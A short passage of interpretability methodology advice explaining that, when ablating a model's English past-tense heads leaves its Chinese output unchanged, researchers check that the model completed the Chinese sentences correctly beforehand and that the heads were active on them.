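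Researchers should check a predicted lack of effect as carefully as a predicted effect. If switching off the English past-tense heads doesn't change the model's output in Chinese, the researcher should check that the model was completing the Chinese sentences correctly beforehand and that the heads were active on them.
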